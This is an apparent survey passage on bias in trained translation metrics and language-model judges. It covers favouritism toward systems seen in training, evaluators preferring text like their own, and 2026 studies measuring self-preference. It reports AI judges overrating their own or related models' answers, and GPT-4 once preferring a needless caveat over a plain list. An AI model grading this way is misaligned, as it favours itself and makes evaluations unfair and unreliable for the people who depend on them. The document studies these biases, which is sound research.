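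To simulate quality drift, Sellam and colleagues used ratings of translations into English from the 2017 WMT competition. They drew the training set mostly from low-rated translations and the test set mostly from high-rated ones, using a "skew factor" to control the strength of this bias. BLEURT without the extra pretraining fell below BERTScore at a training skew of 1.0, and from 1.5 upwards it was also worse than sentence-level BLEU. Full BLEURT stayed ahead of both until the skew reached 3.0, the most extreme setting.

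Part of this decline may simply come from the training set shrinking as the skew grows. At a skew of 3.0, it contains only 11.9% of the original 5,344 rated translations, or about 640. A skewed test set also lowered agreement with human ratings for every metric, including BLEU, which is not trained. The usual explanation is that good translations have similar ratings, which makes them hard to rank. The same problem makes correlations within one dialogue system lower than across several.

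The experiment also splits translations by rating, not by the system that produced them, so it tests unfamiliar quality more than unfamiliar systems. Sellam and colleagues tested unfamiliar systems more directly, using data from nine systems that turn database entries into sentences. In some tests they split the data by system, so that the metric scored systems missing from its training set. BERT fine-tuned directly on these ratings needed about a third of the data to beat the older metrics on most tasks. When the split was by system, it still lagged behind them in judging whether a text conveyed the right meaning. Without any ratings from the new task, BLEURT with the extra pretraining and earlier training on translation ratings performed about as well as BERTScore.

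UNION also avoids dependence on particular systems, by training on bad examples made from human-written stories. Guan and Huang feared that a metric trained on the output of certain generators would learn those generators' peculiarities, so they altered the human stories by repeating phrases or sentences, replacing words, changing the order of events, or adding and removing negations. For comparison, they trained a second model to distinguish human-written stories from stories by the same generators that supplied the test set. Its scores had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.04 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other, against 0.37 for UNION on both. Training on output from the tested systems did not help here, perhaps because the model had learned what separates machine-written stories from human ones, and every test story was machine-written.

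Guan and Huang also built eight test sets that ranged from mostly poor stories to mostly good ones. UNION's accuracy changed the least. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text, was much more accurate on the sets with more good stories, while MoverScore, which compares a story with a reference, was much more accurate on the poorest set than on the best. Neither was trained on human ratings, so a metric's accuracy can depend on the quality of the text even without training on a skewed set of ratings.

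### Lower accuracy and favouritism

All of these results measure accuracy, and low accuracy on unseen systems is not the same as favouritism. If the version of ADEM trained without HRED took a point off every HRED reply, HRED would score lower in any comparison, but the correlation of 0.148 would not change. A metric may also be unable to rank one system's replies correctly and still give them the right score on average.

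Favouritism only shows up in signed errors, which record whether a score is too high or too low. For a system k, let e(k) be the average of the metric's score minus the human rating over k's outputs. One would train the metric once with k's outputs and once without them, using the same amount of data each time, and compare

e(k, seen) − e(k, unseen).

If the difference is positive, training on k's outputs raised k's scores. The difference also has to be measured for the other systems, because leaving out a weak system could raise the metric's scores for every system, which would not be favouritism. ADEM's average score on its test set, for example, was about 2.0, while the human average was about 2.7. A new system that ADEM underrated by 0.6 points would therefore be underrated by roughly as much as the old ones.

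The difference can also be negative, if raters disliked k and the metric learned to mark down its habits.

The ADEM, BLEURT, UNION and OpenMEVA studies report only correlations or Kendall's tau, not errors of this kind for seen and unseen systems. The SysDep measure of von Däniken and colleagues uses signed deviations for each system, but their analysis does not compare seen with unseen systems.

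### What COMET learns to expect

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the direction of changes, but by language and year instead of by system. COMET is a family of trained translation metrics that includes COMET-22. In its training data, the average human rating on a scale from 0 to 1 ranges from 0.51 for German-to-Czech to 0.91 for Hindi-to-Bengali, perhaps because some language pairs attracted better systems. A model trained on all the pairs together could learn to predict high scores for some languages and low scores for others, regardless of the quality of the translation.

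To test this, Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET several times, each time keeping only the highest-rated or lowest-rated 75% of the translations for one language pair. They then scored the same test translations with each version.

| Training data | Average score, English–German | Average score, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Best 75% of English–German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
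| Worst 75% of English–German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Best 75% of English–Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Worst 75% of English–Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Within each language pair, training on better examples raised the scores of the same translations, and training on worse examples lowered them. The effect sometimes spread to the other pair. For example, removing the worst English–Chinese translations from training raised English–German scores by 0.013.

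In a second experiment, Zouhar and colleagues put the year of the competition in front of every translation in the metric's training data, where the average human rating had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. They then put different years in front of the same test set. Its average score was 0.737 when it was labelled 2019 and 0.749 when it was labelled 2021, so changing the label alone reproduced a little under half of the rise in human ratings. Labels for years missing from the training data produced scores between 0.736 and 0.747, with no steady rise for later years.

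Neither effect would normally change a ranking, because all the systems in an English–German comparison translate into the same language in the same year and would gain or lose about the same amount. Favouritism would require a clue that differs between systems. Zouhar and colleagues warn that the style of the output could be such a clue, but they did not test this.

Trained metrics can learn a lot from the translation alone. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, included a metric called sentinel-cand-mqm in the 2024 WMT metrics competition. It is given neither the source sentence nor a reference, so it cannot check whether a translation is correct. Its average agreement with human experts was still 0.650, higher than BERTScore (0.617) and BLEU (0.589), which both compare the translation with a reference. Some of what it learned must be legitimate, since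 awkward text is often bad translation. But a metric that relies on such signs could also penalise a new system that writes well in an unusual way.

### Old metrics and translations by language models

General language models can test whether trained metrics misjudge unfamiliar systems, because they translate differently from the specialised systems whose outputs fill the older training sets. The 2024 competition included GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. COMET-22 was trained mainly on ratings from the competitions of 2017 to 2019, and BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, on ratings from 2015 to 2019.

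Both metrics agreed with the experts more than the older metrics that had not learned from ratings. Their average agreement was 0.688 and 0.686, compared with 0.630 for the best of those older metrics, YiSi-1, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in the translation and the reference. Freitag and colleagues conclude that trained metrics remain effective on translations by language models. Some of the leading metrics, which scored around 0.72, had been trained on more recent ratings, but they also differed in size and design.

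The results for ranking whole systems are less uniform. The measure of agreement used here also accounts for how certain each ranking is, and its maximum is 1. For English to German, COMET-22 scored 0.879 and BLEU 0.736. For Japanese to Chinese, COMET-22 scored 0.813, slightly below YiSi-1 at 0.835.

These results limit how much favouritism there can be, but they don't rule it out. The competition also included conventional translation services and human translations, so a metric that scored all language models far too low would have put many pairs of systems in the wrong order. A smaller penalty, or one that affected only a single model, could go unnoticed in the official results because the organisers assessed only how well metrics rank systems and translations, not whether the scores themselves were right.

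The 2025 results were quite different. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on 16 language pairs and again included COMET-22, with the same training data as before. Language models used as raters were best at ranking whole systems. For single passages, the top metrics were YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. None of these three had learned from human ratings, yet they outranked trained metrics that had done well in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

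Unfamiliar systems could be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because entries built for the 2025 competition also ranked below the three older metrics. The organisers had also chosen texts that were longer and harder to translate, and had added languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which covers the same competition, notes that trained metrics struggle with languages that have little data, and that their reliability is less well established on whole paragraphs than on sentences. Human raters saw only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This selection could have suited metrics that respond to differences in wording.

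The choice of test systems can change which metric looks best. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) compared two trained metrics, a large version of CometKiwi and a version of MetricX. CometKiwi gives more weight to whether a translation preserves the meaning, while MetricX balances meaning and fluency more evenly. On the usual WMT data, CometKiwi agreed better with human raters. Adding artificial systems so that both qualities counted more equally put MetricX ahead. A metric could therefore appear to get worse on new systems only because those systems differ from each other in different ways than the old ones did.

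In both 2024 and 2025, the organisers used automatic scores to help decide which systems human raters would evaluate. A new system that the metrics badly underrated might therefore never have reached a human rater. The error would then be missing from the results, and more ratings of the same kind would not reveal it. For the 2025 preliminary ranking, the organisers combined several trained metrics with language-model judges to make this kind of mistake less likely. They also warn, however, that the scores of different trained metrics are often highly correlated, in which case the metrics may well underrate the same systems.

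## Why would an evaluator prefer text that resembles its own model's output?

An evaluator can favour some systems even if it was never trained on human ratings. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that a reference-free evaluator is really a text generator and gives higher scores to systems whose output resembles what it would produce. A related explanation is that language models overrate text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own.

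### From scoring to generating

A translation model contains a function θ(x, y), which gives a score to an output y for an input x. To translate, the model searches for the output with the highest score:

f(x) = the y that maximises θ(x, y).

A reference-free evaluator M also needs only the input and the output, so one can run the same search on it:

g(x) = the y that maximises M(x, y).

The search may be slow, but in principle it turns the evaluator into a generator. This doesn't work with a reference-based metric, which also needs a human reference that a system doesn't have when it translates.

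By definition, no system can score higher than g(x). Deutsch and colleagues add that other systems' scores depend on how closely their outputs resemble g(x). A translation better than g(x) would then be penalised for differing from it.

The argument for a bias depends on how real evaluators score text, because the definition alone doesn't establish one. A bilingual person who rates translations without a reference also uses only x and y, and would rate some translation highest. If M always matched true quality, g(x) would be the best possible translation. Scores also don't have to fall with distance from g(x), because a very different translation might be almost as good.

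### The cat and the hangover

Prism-src is the simplest case because it is a translation model. It scores a translation by the average log-probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), given the source text. Deutsch and colleagues had the model translate a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* can mean a cat or a hangover, and in the model's translation the man "has only one powerful cat". The model's translation scored −0.4, while the human translation, which used the hangover meaning, scored −1.6. If the logarithms are natural, the typical token had a probability of about 67% in the mistranslation and 20% in the correct one.

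Their other example contains "mit Mann und Maus", an idiom for using every available means. The literal translation, "with man and mouse", scored −0.4 and the human translation −4.8. The human translation may deserve some of that penalty, because it omits the name Mainz, which is in the source.

The larger tests used translations in 18 language pairs from the 2019 WMT competition and two sets of news summaries. For each of three evaluators, Deutsch and colleagues searched for the output with the highest score. They then used that output as a pseudo-reference, a machine-made text that replaces the human reference in a reference-based metric. This let them check whether the evaluator gave higher scores to systems whose outputs resembled the pseudo-reference.

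| Evaluator | How it scores an output | How the researchers searched for its best output | Correlation of its scores with similarity to that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | Average log-probability under a translation model | Translating with that model | 0.95 |
| COMET-QE | Predicted human rating, from the source and the translation | Taking the highest-scoring of several translations by another model | 0.92 |
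| QuestEval | Share of questions drawn from the article or the summary that the other text answers correctly | Adding article sentences one by one, always the one that raises the score most | 0.88 |

The correlations compare whole systems and are averaged over language pairs or datasets. Similarity is measured with BERTScore for translations and with QAEval, a question-based metric, for summaries. Other similarity measures gave somewhat lower average correlations.

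All three searches found outputs that scored higher than those of every competing system. In German-to-English translation, the best competing system scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, while outputs chosen from a set of candidates by COMET-QE scored 0.478. By reference-based metrics such as BLEURT and ROUGE, however, the search outputs were often average or worse. Nobody rated them by hand, which Deutsch and colleagues say would have cost too much. Reference-based metrics can underrate good translations, so the quality of these outputs remains uncertain.

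Prism-src scored the human translation below all but one of the German-to-English systems, and QuestEval scored the human summaries below those of nearly all the summarisers. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains these results. Prism-src's model was trained on standard translation data, as were the systems it scored, and part of QuestEval was trained on the same news summaries as the summarisers. Models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, which human writers don't share. This explanation assumes that the human texts were better, which is likely, but nobody rated them for this study.

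### Does resemblance distort rankings?

Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, had already looked for such a bias and found no evidence of it in rankings. They built a larger version of the Prism model, translated the 2019 test texts with it, and used BLEU to measure how closely each competing system's output resembled these translations. If the evaluator favoured similar output, it should have ranked the most similar system higher than human raters did and the least similar one lower. Instead, it ranked each of them too high in some language pairs and too low in others.

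They also found that an evaluator can correctly rank systems that translate better than it does. Their model was only around the middle of the field as a translator, as measured by BLEU. Human raters found a significant difference between the two systems in 885 pairs. The model also found a significant difference, in the right order, for 88% of these pairs, compared with 87% for BLEU, but it put more pairs in the wrong order (61 against 37). Translation ability still helped. For English to German, a model of competition standard reached a correlation of 0.913 with human ratings, while the multilingual model at its original size reached 0.730.

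Deutsch and colleagues reply that their correlations show a bias exists, and that Agrawal and colleagues only found no sign that it harmed the rankings. But the correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because good translations of the same text tend to resemble each other. A good system would usually be close to a good pseudo-reference and also score well, even if the evaluator gave no credit for resemblance. High correlations are also common at the level of whole systems. In the same competition, BLEU's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.911 after Agrawal and colleagues removed outlying systems.

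The ranking test also has weaknesses, since it covers only the closest and most distant system in each language pair, and a small bonus may not change a system's rank. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that their model's translations were unusually far from those of most competitors, possibly because it had learned many languages at once. Perhaps no competitor was close enough to benefit much.

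The two results are compatible if the competing systems all resemble the evaluator's model to a similar degree. The evaluator would then inflate their scores by similar amounts, which would not affect how the machines rank against each other, but a human translator's score would not be inflated and would rank too low. Agrawal and colleagues tested only machine translation systems, so they could not have detected this bias against human translators. Ito and colleagues, who contrast the two studies in their survey, call for further investigation.

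### What changes when an evaluator learns from human ratings?

COMET-QE gave human translations low scores less often than Prism-src did. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to COMET-QE's training on human ratings, including ratings of human translations. It could therefore learn signs of quality that differ from the patterns typical of translation models' output.

COMET-QE's similarity correlation of 0.92 is also harder to interpret. COMET-QE can't write translations, so its pseudo-references were chosen from candidates produced by Facebook's entry in the 2019 competition. Similarity to these texts is partly a sign of quality, because they came from a competition-level translator.

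The formal part of the argument applies to every evaluator that uses only the input and output, including reward models and most language-model judges. Each gives some output the highest score, and that output may be bad. The claim that they favour machine-like text also depends on the evaluator and the systems having learned the same habits. Fitting an evaluator to human ratings should weaken this preference.

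A language model used as a judge can grade text that it also wrote. But unlike Prism-src's score, the judge's score does not necessarily depend on how probable the text is.

### Do judges overrate predictable text?

Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)),

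where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Prism-src's score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the sentence with the cat had a perplexity of about 1.5 and the one with the hangover about 5.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether judges' scores follow probability in the same way. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score texts that people had already rated, some written from database facts and others correcting ungrammatical sentences. For each text, they computed the log-probability and the difference between the judge's score and the human score, after putting both scores on the same scale. The rank correlation between log-probability and this difference is positive if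 the judge overrates probable text and underrates improbable text. It was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama on the database sentences, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the corrections.

On the database sentences, the bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense because a probable sentence is often fluent but may still be irrelevant.

The formula uses the probability of the whole text, which falls as the text gets longer, so a preference for short outputs could account for part of the effect. Also, the necessary probabilities weren't available from GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's. The larger bias is therefore GPT-3.5's tendency to overrate text to which Llama assigns high probability, which isn't self-preference.

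Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, linked self-preference to perplexity. They used 33,000 chatbot conversations in which users had chosen between two responses. For each of six open models, they grouped the response pairs by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the model and the users chose the first response. Four of the six models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than the users did, as did several Llama models in a further test.

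The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own response from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, all the judges except Dolly and StableLM chose their own responses about as often as they chose other models' responses. For all six judges, their own responses were more predictable on average than those of other models. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text.

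The main gap in this evidence is that perplexities weren't available for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study. Wataoka and colleagues suggest a somewhat different cause for GPT-4's preference. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first said that it couldn't see physical objects. As a judge, it preferred this answer to the plain list that the user liked better. It may have favoured the answer for following its own rules about how to respond.

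One of the open models, from the Open Assistant project, also fits the theory poorly. It favoured predictable text more than users did, and its own responses were more predictable to it, but it slightly underrated them, so a preference for predictable text doesn't always produce self-preference.

### Later tests of the likelihood account

The most direct support comes from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), in which judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from all four families, but never responses they had generated themselves. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's family and −1.38 for the others, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

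After controls for quality, length and other features, judges had about 35% higher odds of favouring a response if it came from a model in their own family. Once the analysis also accounted for how predictable each response was to the judge, this fell to about 12%. The coefficient for shared family dropped by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of family preference that predictability causes, because something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. A proper test would change how predictable a response is without changing its quality. Their measure of predictability also covers only the first 400 characters of each response.

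Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge's choices between answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preferences and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge chose an English answer more often over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

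Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check outputs against lists of yes-or-no requirements. They measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. If predictability fully explained self-preference, this ratio should be close to 1 among equally predictable texts. In the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. Only the programming result clearly contradicts the likelihood account, and even there a judge's own outputs might be the most predictable texts in that quarter. The estimates for less predictable texts are too uncertain to test the account.

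Pombal and colleagues found a clearer divide on programming tasks when they asked each judge whether it had written an output. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On instruction following, the two ratios were too close to tell apart. Recognition isn't necessarily a rival explanation to predictability, since a model might recognise its own text because the text is predictable to it.

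A judge may also find other models' text nearly as familiar as its own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between these descriptions and human-written ones. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human versions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time. Across the three kinds of description, models chose their own text just 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6.

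This fits Deutsch and colleagues' finding that human-written text can score lower than machine text, although Żatuchin did not measure perplexity. It explains self-preference less well. If each model's own text is the most predictable to it, the model should also have chosen that text noticeably more often, unless any model's text is already so much more predictable than a person's that the remaining differences hardly matter.

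Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, judges favoured their own choices by an average of only 0.003 points. This is consistent with self-preference depending on familiar wording, and suggests that familiar content alone isn't enough to produce it.

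Chae and colleagues found that judges scored the same selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The sentences were identical in both cases, so their predictability can't explain the difference.

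## How much do language-model judges favour their own text when quality is held equal?

A judge that often prefers its own answers may just write good ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered the same medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of rival answers, yet it still favoured them slightly, because the other judges ranked them even lower.

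To detect a bias, researchers must hold quality fixed while authorship changes. Several studies from 2026 do this in different ways, and their results range from strong self-preference to none. Some judges mark their own text down.

### Wrong answers as a control

In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured self-preference using cases where a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct rival answer. These mistakes need not come from favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one.

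Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. When a judge had answered a question wrongly, they looked for other models that had also got it wrong, and put those wrong answers up against the same correct one. Self-preference is then

P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

Qwen2.5-72B got 50 questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. It voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 42.7%. The 62.0% figure alone overstates the bias, because only the 19.3-point difference depended on who had written the answer.

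Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This figure averages the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding news summaries, and the reductions varied. In 17 of the combinations, the judge had no self-preference left or favoured the other models' answers. Favouring the other models' answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which raises the average.

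Elsewhere, the remaining bias was substantial. On MMLU, four of the five largest judges favoured their own wrong answers by 7 to 23 points. In mathematics, only two of eleven judges showed a clear self-preference, though some had as few as 20 wrong answers to test. On open-ended requests, where three other models decided which answer was worse, self-preference ranged from −2 points for a small Qwen model to 23 for Gemma 2 9B.

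Two wrong answers may not be equally wrong, and a judge that chose option C will rate another model's answer of C above an answer of D. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise.

Pombal and colleagues made a related comparison using computer code, where automatic tests show which programs fail. They asked 12 judges whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Eight judges wrongly predicted a pass clearly more often for their own programs than for those of unrelated models. The ratio was between 1.2 and 2.2 for six of them, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5, both from OpenAI.

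GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it judged 97% of the tests correctly. It seldom passed faulty code it hadn't written, so even a modest error rate on its own code is large by comparison. Its failures also tended to involve programs that were hard to judge. Among programs of similar difficulty, its ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15 wherever it had failures to compare. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 on the hardest programs, so difficulty may explain more of that model's result.

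A model may also miss the same bug when it writes code and when it checks it. That would inflate its score even if it did not favour its own style.

When the requirements were simple, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own outputs, with ratios of 1.08 and 1.30.

### Answers with equal scores

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 requests from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

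Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they used pairs written by two other models, designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine chose them less often than the baseline, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

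Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. By their definition, every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that picks the longer answer both times picks the target only once, so its preference cancels out and the baseline can't exceed 50%. If the judge's own answers are long, though, the same preference can push its self-choice rate close to 100%. The subtraction corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but part of LongCat's bias could still be a general preference that its own writing happens to match.

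The negative results are ambiguous too. A judge that doesn't choose its own answer both times may prefer the other answer, or its choice may depend on the order of the answers. The measure of equal quality also depends on how GPT-5 and Gemini rate answers. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude could be right to choose the alternatives. Three human experts checked the method on difficult cases by grouping answers of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

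### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge. They used 620 questions that US physicians had submitted through the OpenEvidence platform, and two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line. Each judge saw all eight answers in random order, without names, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8. The bias for one answer is

D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

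GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias. On average, it ranked its own answers above 89.5% of those from its seven rivals, which gives an average rank of about 1.7 (1 + 0.105 × 7). The other judges gave the same answers an average rank of about 4.7, so D is about 3 places (2.94 in the published results).

All eight judges had a positive D, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94, with an average of 1.22. The average hardly changed when judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria (1.26 on 100 of the questions). It was lower on 200 simulated consultations, where judges ranked whole conversations with a patient, at between 0.53 and 0.62 depending on conversation length.

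D is hard to compare across individual judges because it depends on how outside judges ranked the model's answers. Outside judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and its D of 0.97 is almost the maximum. The two Qwen models' answers were ranked near the bottom, and a judge that ranks somewhat at random will tend to move such answers up, whoever wrote them. Entirely random ranking would have given Qwen 3.8 27B a D of about 2.5, so a little extra randomness could account for all of its 0.32. Randomness can't explain the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, because it would have pushed their answers down.

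Ansari and colleagues also compared scores on a scale from 0 to 5, with different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of rivals. A strict judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own, so the ranking is the better measure of favouritism.

Physicians have not finished rating the answers, so a judge that disagrees with the others about its own answer may be right, but all eight can't be. Each comparison between two answers has one winner and one loser, so in a correct ranking the models would beat their rivals 50% of the time on average. The eight judges gave themselves an average of 65%, which puts their own answers 1.07 places too high. The other 0.15 places in the average of 1.22 come from the way D works, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other models' answers down and makes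 the outside rankings of those answers slightly worse.

### Do judges favour their relatives?

The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study never saw their own answers, so the study separates family preference from self-preference. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each of the four model families compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). If the two orders gave different winners, the pair counted as a tie.

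The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflects how well each family writes. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% support and the other three families 46.0% on average, so it looks strongly biased, by 16 points. The Yi judge looks unbiased because it gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. However, Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and across the four families this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

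Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support that the same family's answers received from different judges.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

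The last column is calculated from unrounded figures. Qwen's apparent bias shrinks by half, and Yi, which had looked fair, proves as biased as Qwen. The Yi judge rated its family's weak answers about as highly as other models' weak answers, while the other judges rated them lower.

The average preference was 6.7 points. Human ratings support interpreting this as bias. On 248 pairs where two human raters agreed, judges had about 45% higher odds of favouring an answer from their own family, or 47% after controlling for the human verdict. But the raters often disagreed on other pairs, so some difference in quality could remain.

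The 6.7-point preference may be an underestimate, because judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and treating these as ties hides any preference in them. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the preference was 21 points. But those pairs come disproportionately from steadier judges such as Qwen, so the 21 points isn't a corrected estimate. The 6.7-point average also depends heavily on Qwen, falling to 3.7 points without its verdicts.

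The medical rankings suggest a larger family preference. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say that this can't be separated from self-preference, since each judge's ranking of its own answer is part of the average. But if both published figures are simple averages over the same rankings, they do imply a split. Let S be the advantage that a model's answer gets from its own judge, and F the advantage it gets from the other model in its family, both relative to judges from other families. Then

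(S + F)/2 = 1.27 and S − F/7 = 1.22.

The second equation contains F because the related model is one of the seven outside judges. The solution is S ≈ 1.39 and F ≈ 1.16, so a judge favoured the related model's answers almost as much as its own.

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses human raters for comparison, in a study of translation into Chinese from English and Russian. A version of GPT-4o judged translations by a slightly earlier version of itself, and Qwen2.5 judged translations by Qwen2. Both judges favoured the older model from their own line more than the human raters did, in accuracy, fluency and style. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't give the size of the effect.

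### Where the results disagree

The measures use different units, so the sizes below aren't directly comparable, but the signs are.

| Study | Material | Comparison | Range or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Multiple choice, mathematics, code, open-ended requests | Own wrong or worse answers against other models' | −13 to +23 points |
| Pombal and colleagues | Code | Own failed tests against unrelated models' | Ratio of 0.8 to 20 |
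| Yang and colleagues | Everyday requests | Own answers against equally scored answers | −23 to +31 points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Medical questions | Own judge against seven other judges | +0.3 to +2.9 places out of 8 |
| Awuni and colleagues | Everyday requests (family preference only) | Own family's judge against three other judges | +3 to +8 points |
| Chae and colleagues | Sets of ready-made story ingredients | Own selections against others, after controls | Average of 0.003 on a 7-point scale |

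When quality is held equal, self-preference is clearest in programming, in medical rankings, and in multiple-choice questions judged by some of the larger models. Most judges show little sign of it in mathematics. For everyday requests, some models favour their own text and others favour text written by others.

The results differ partly because the studies asked judges for different kinds of verdict. When Pombal and colleagues gave judges the same material in several formats, self-preference was much stronger in direct comparisons of two outputs than when judges checked a list of requirements or gave a score. Ansari and colleagues asked for full rankings, where a small preference is enough to move an answer past several others of similar quality. This could easily happen in their study, where the five middle models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6.

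Self-preference seems to change scores less when judges use long checklists. Pombal and colleagues had the same 12 judges grade medical conversations against detailed lists of requirements, and compared the results with a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Nine of the 12 had a bias within about 2 points of zero, and some of those nine scored themselves too low. Some of the 12 judges were also among the five voters, which would make their own bias look smaller.

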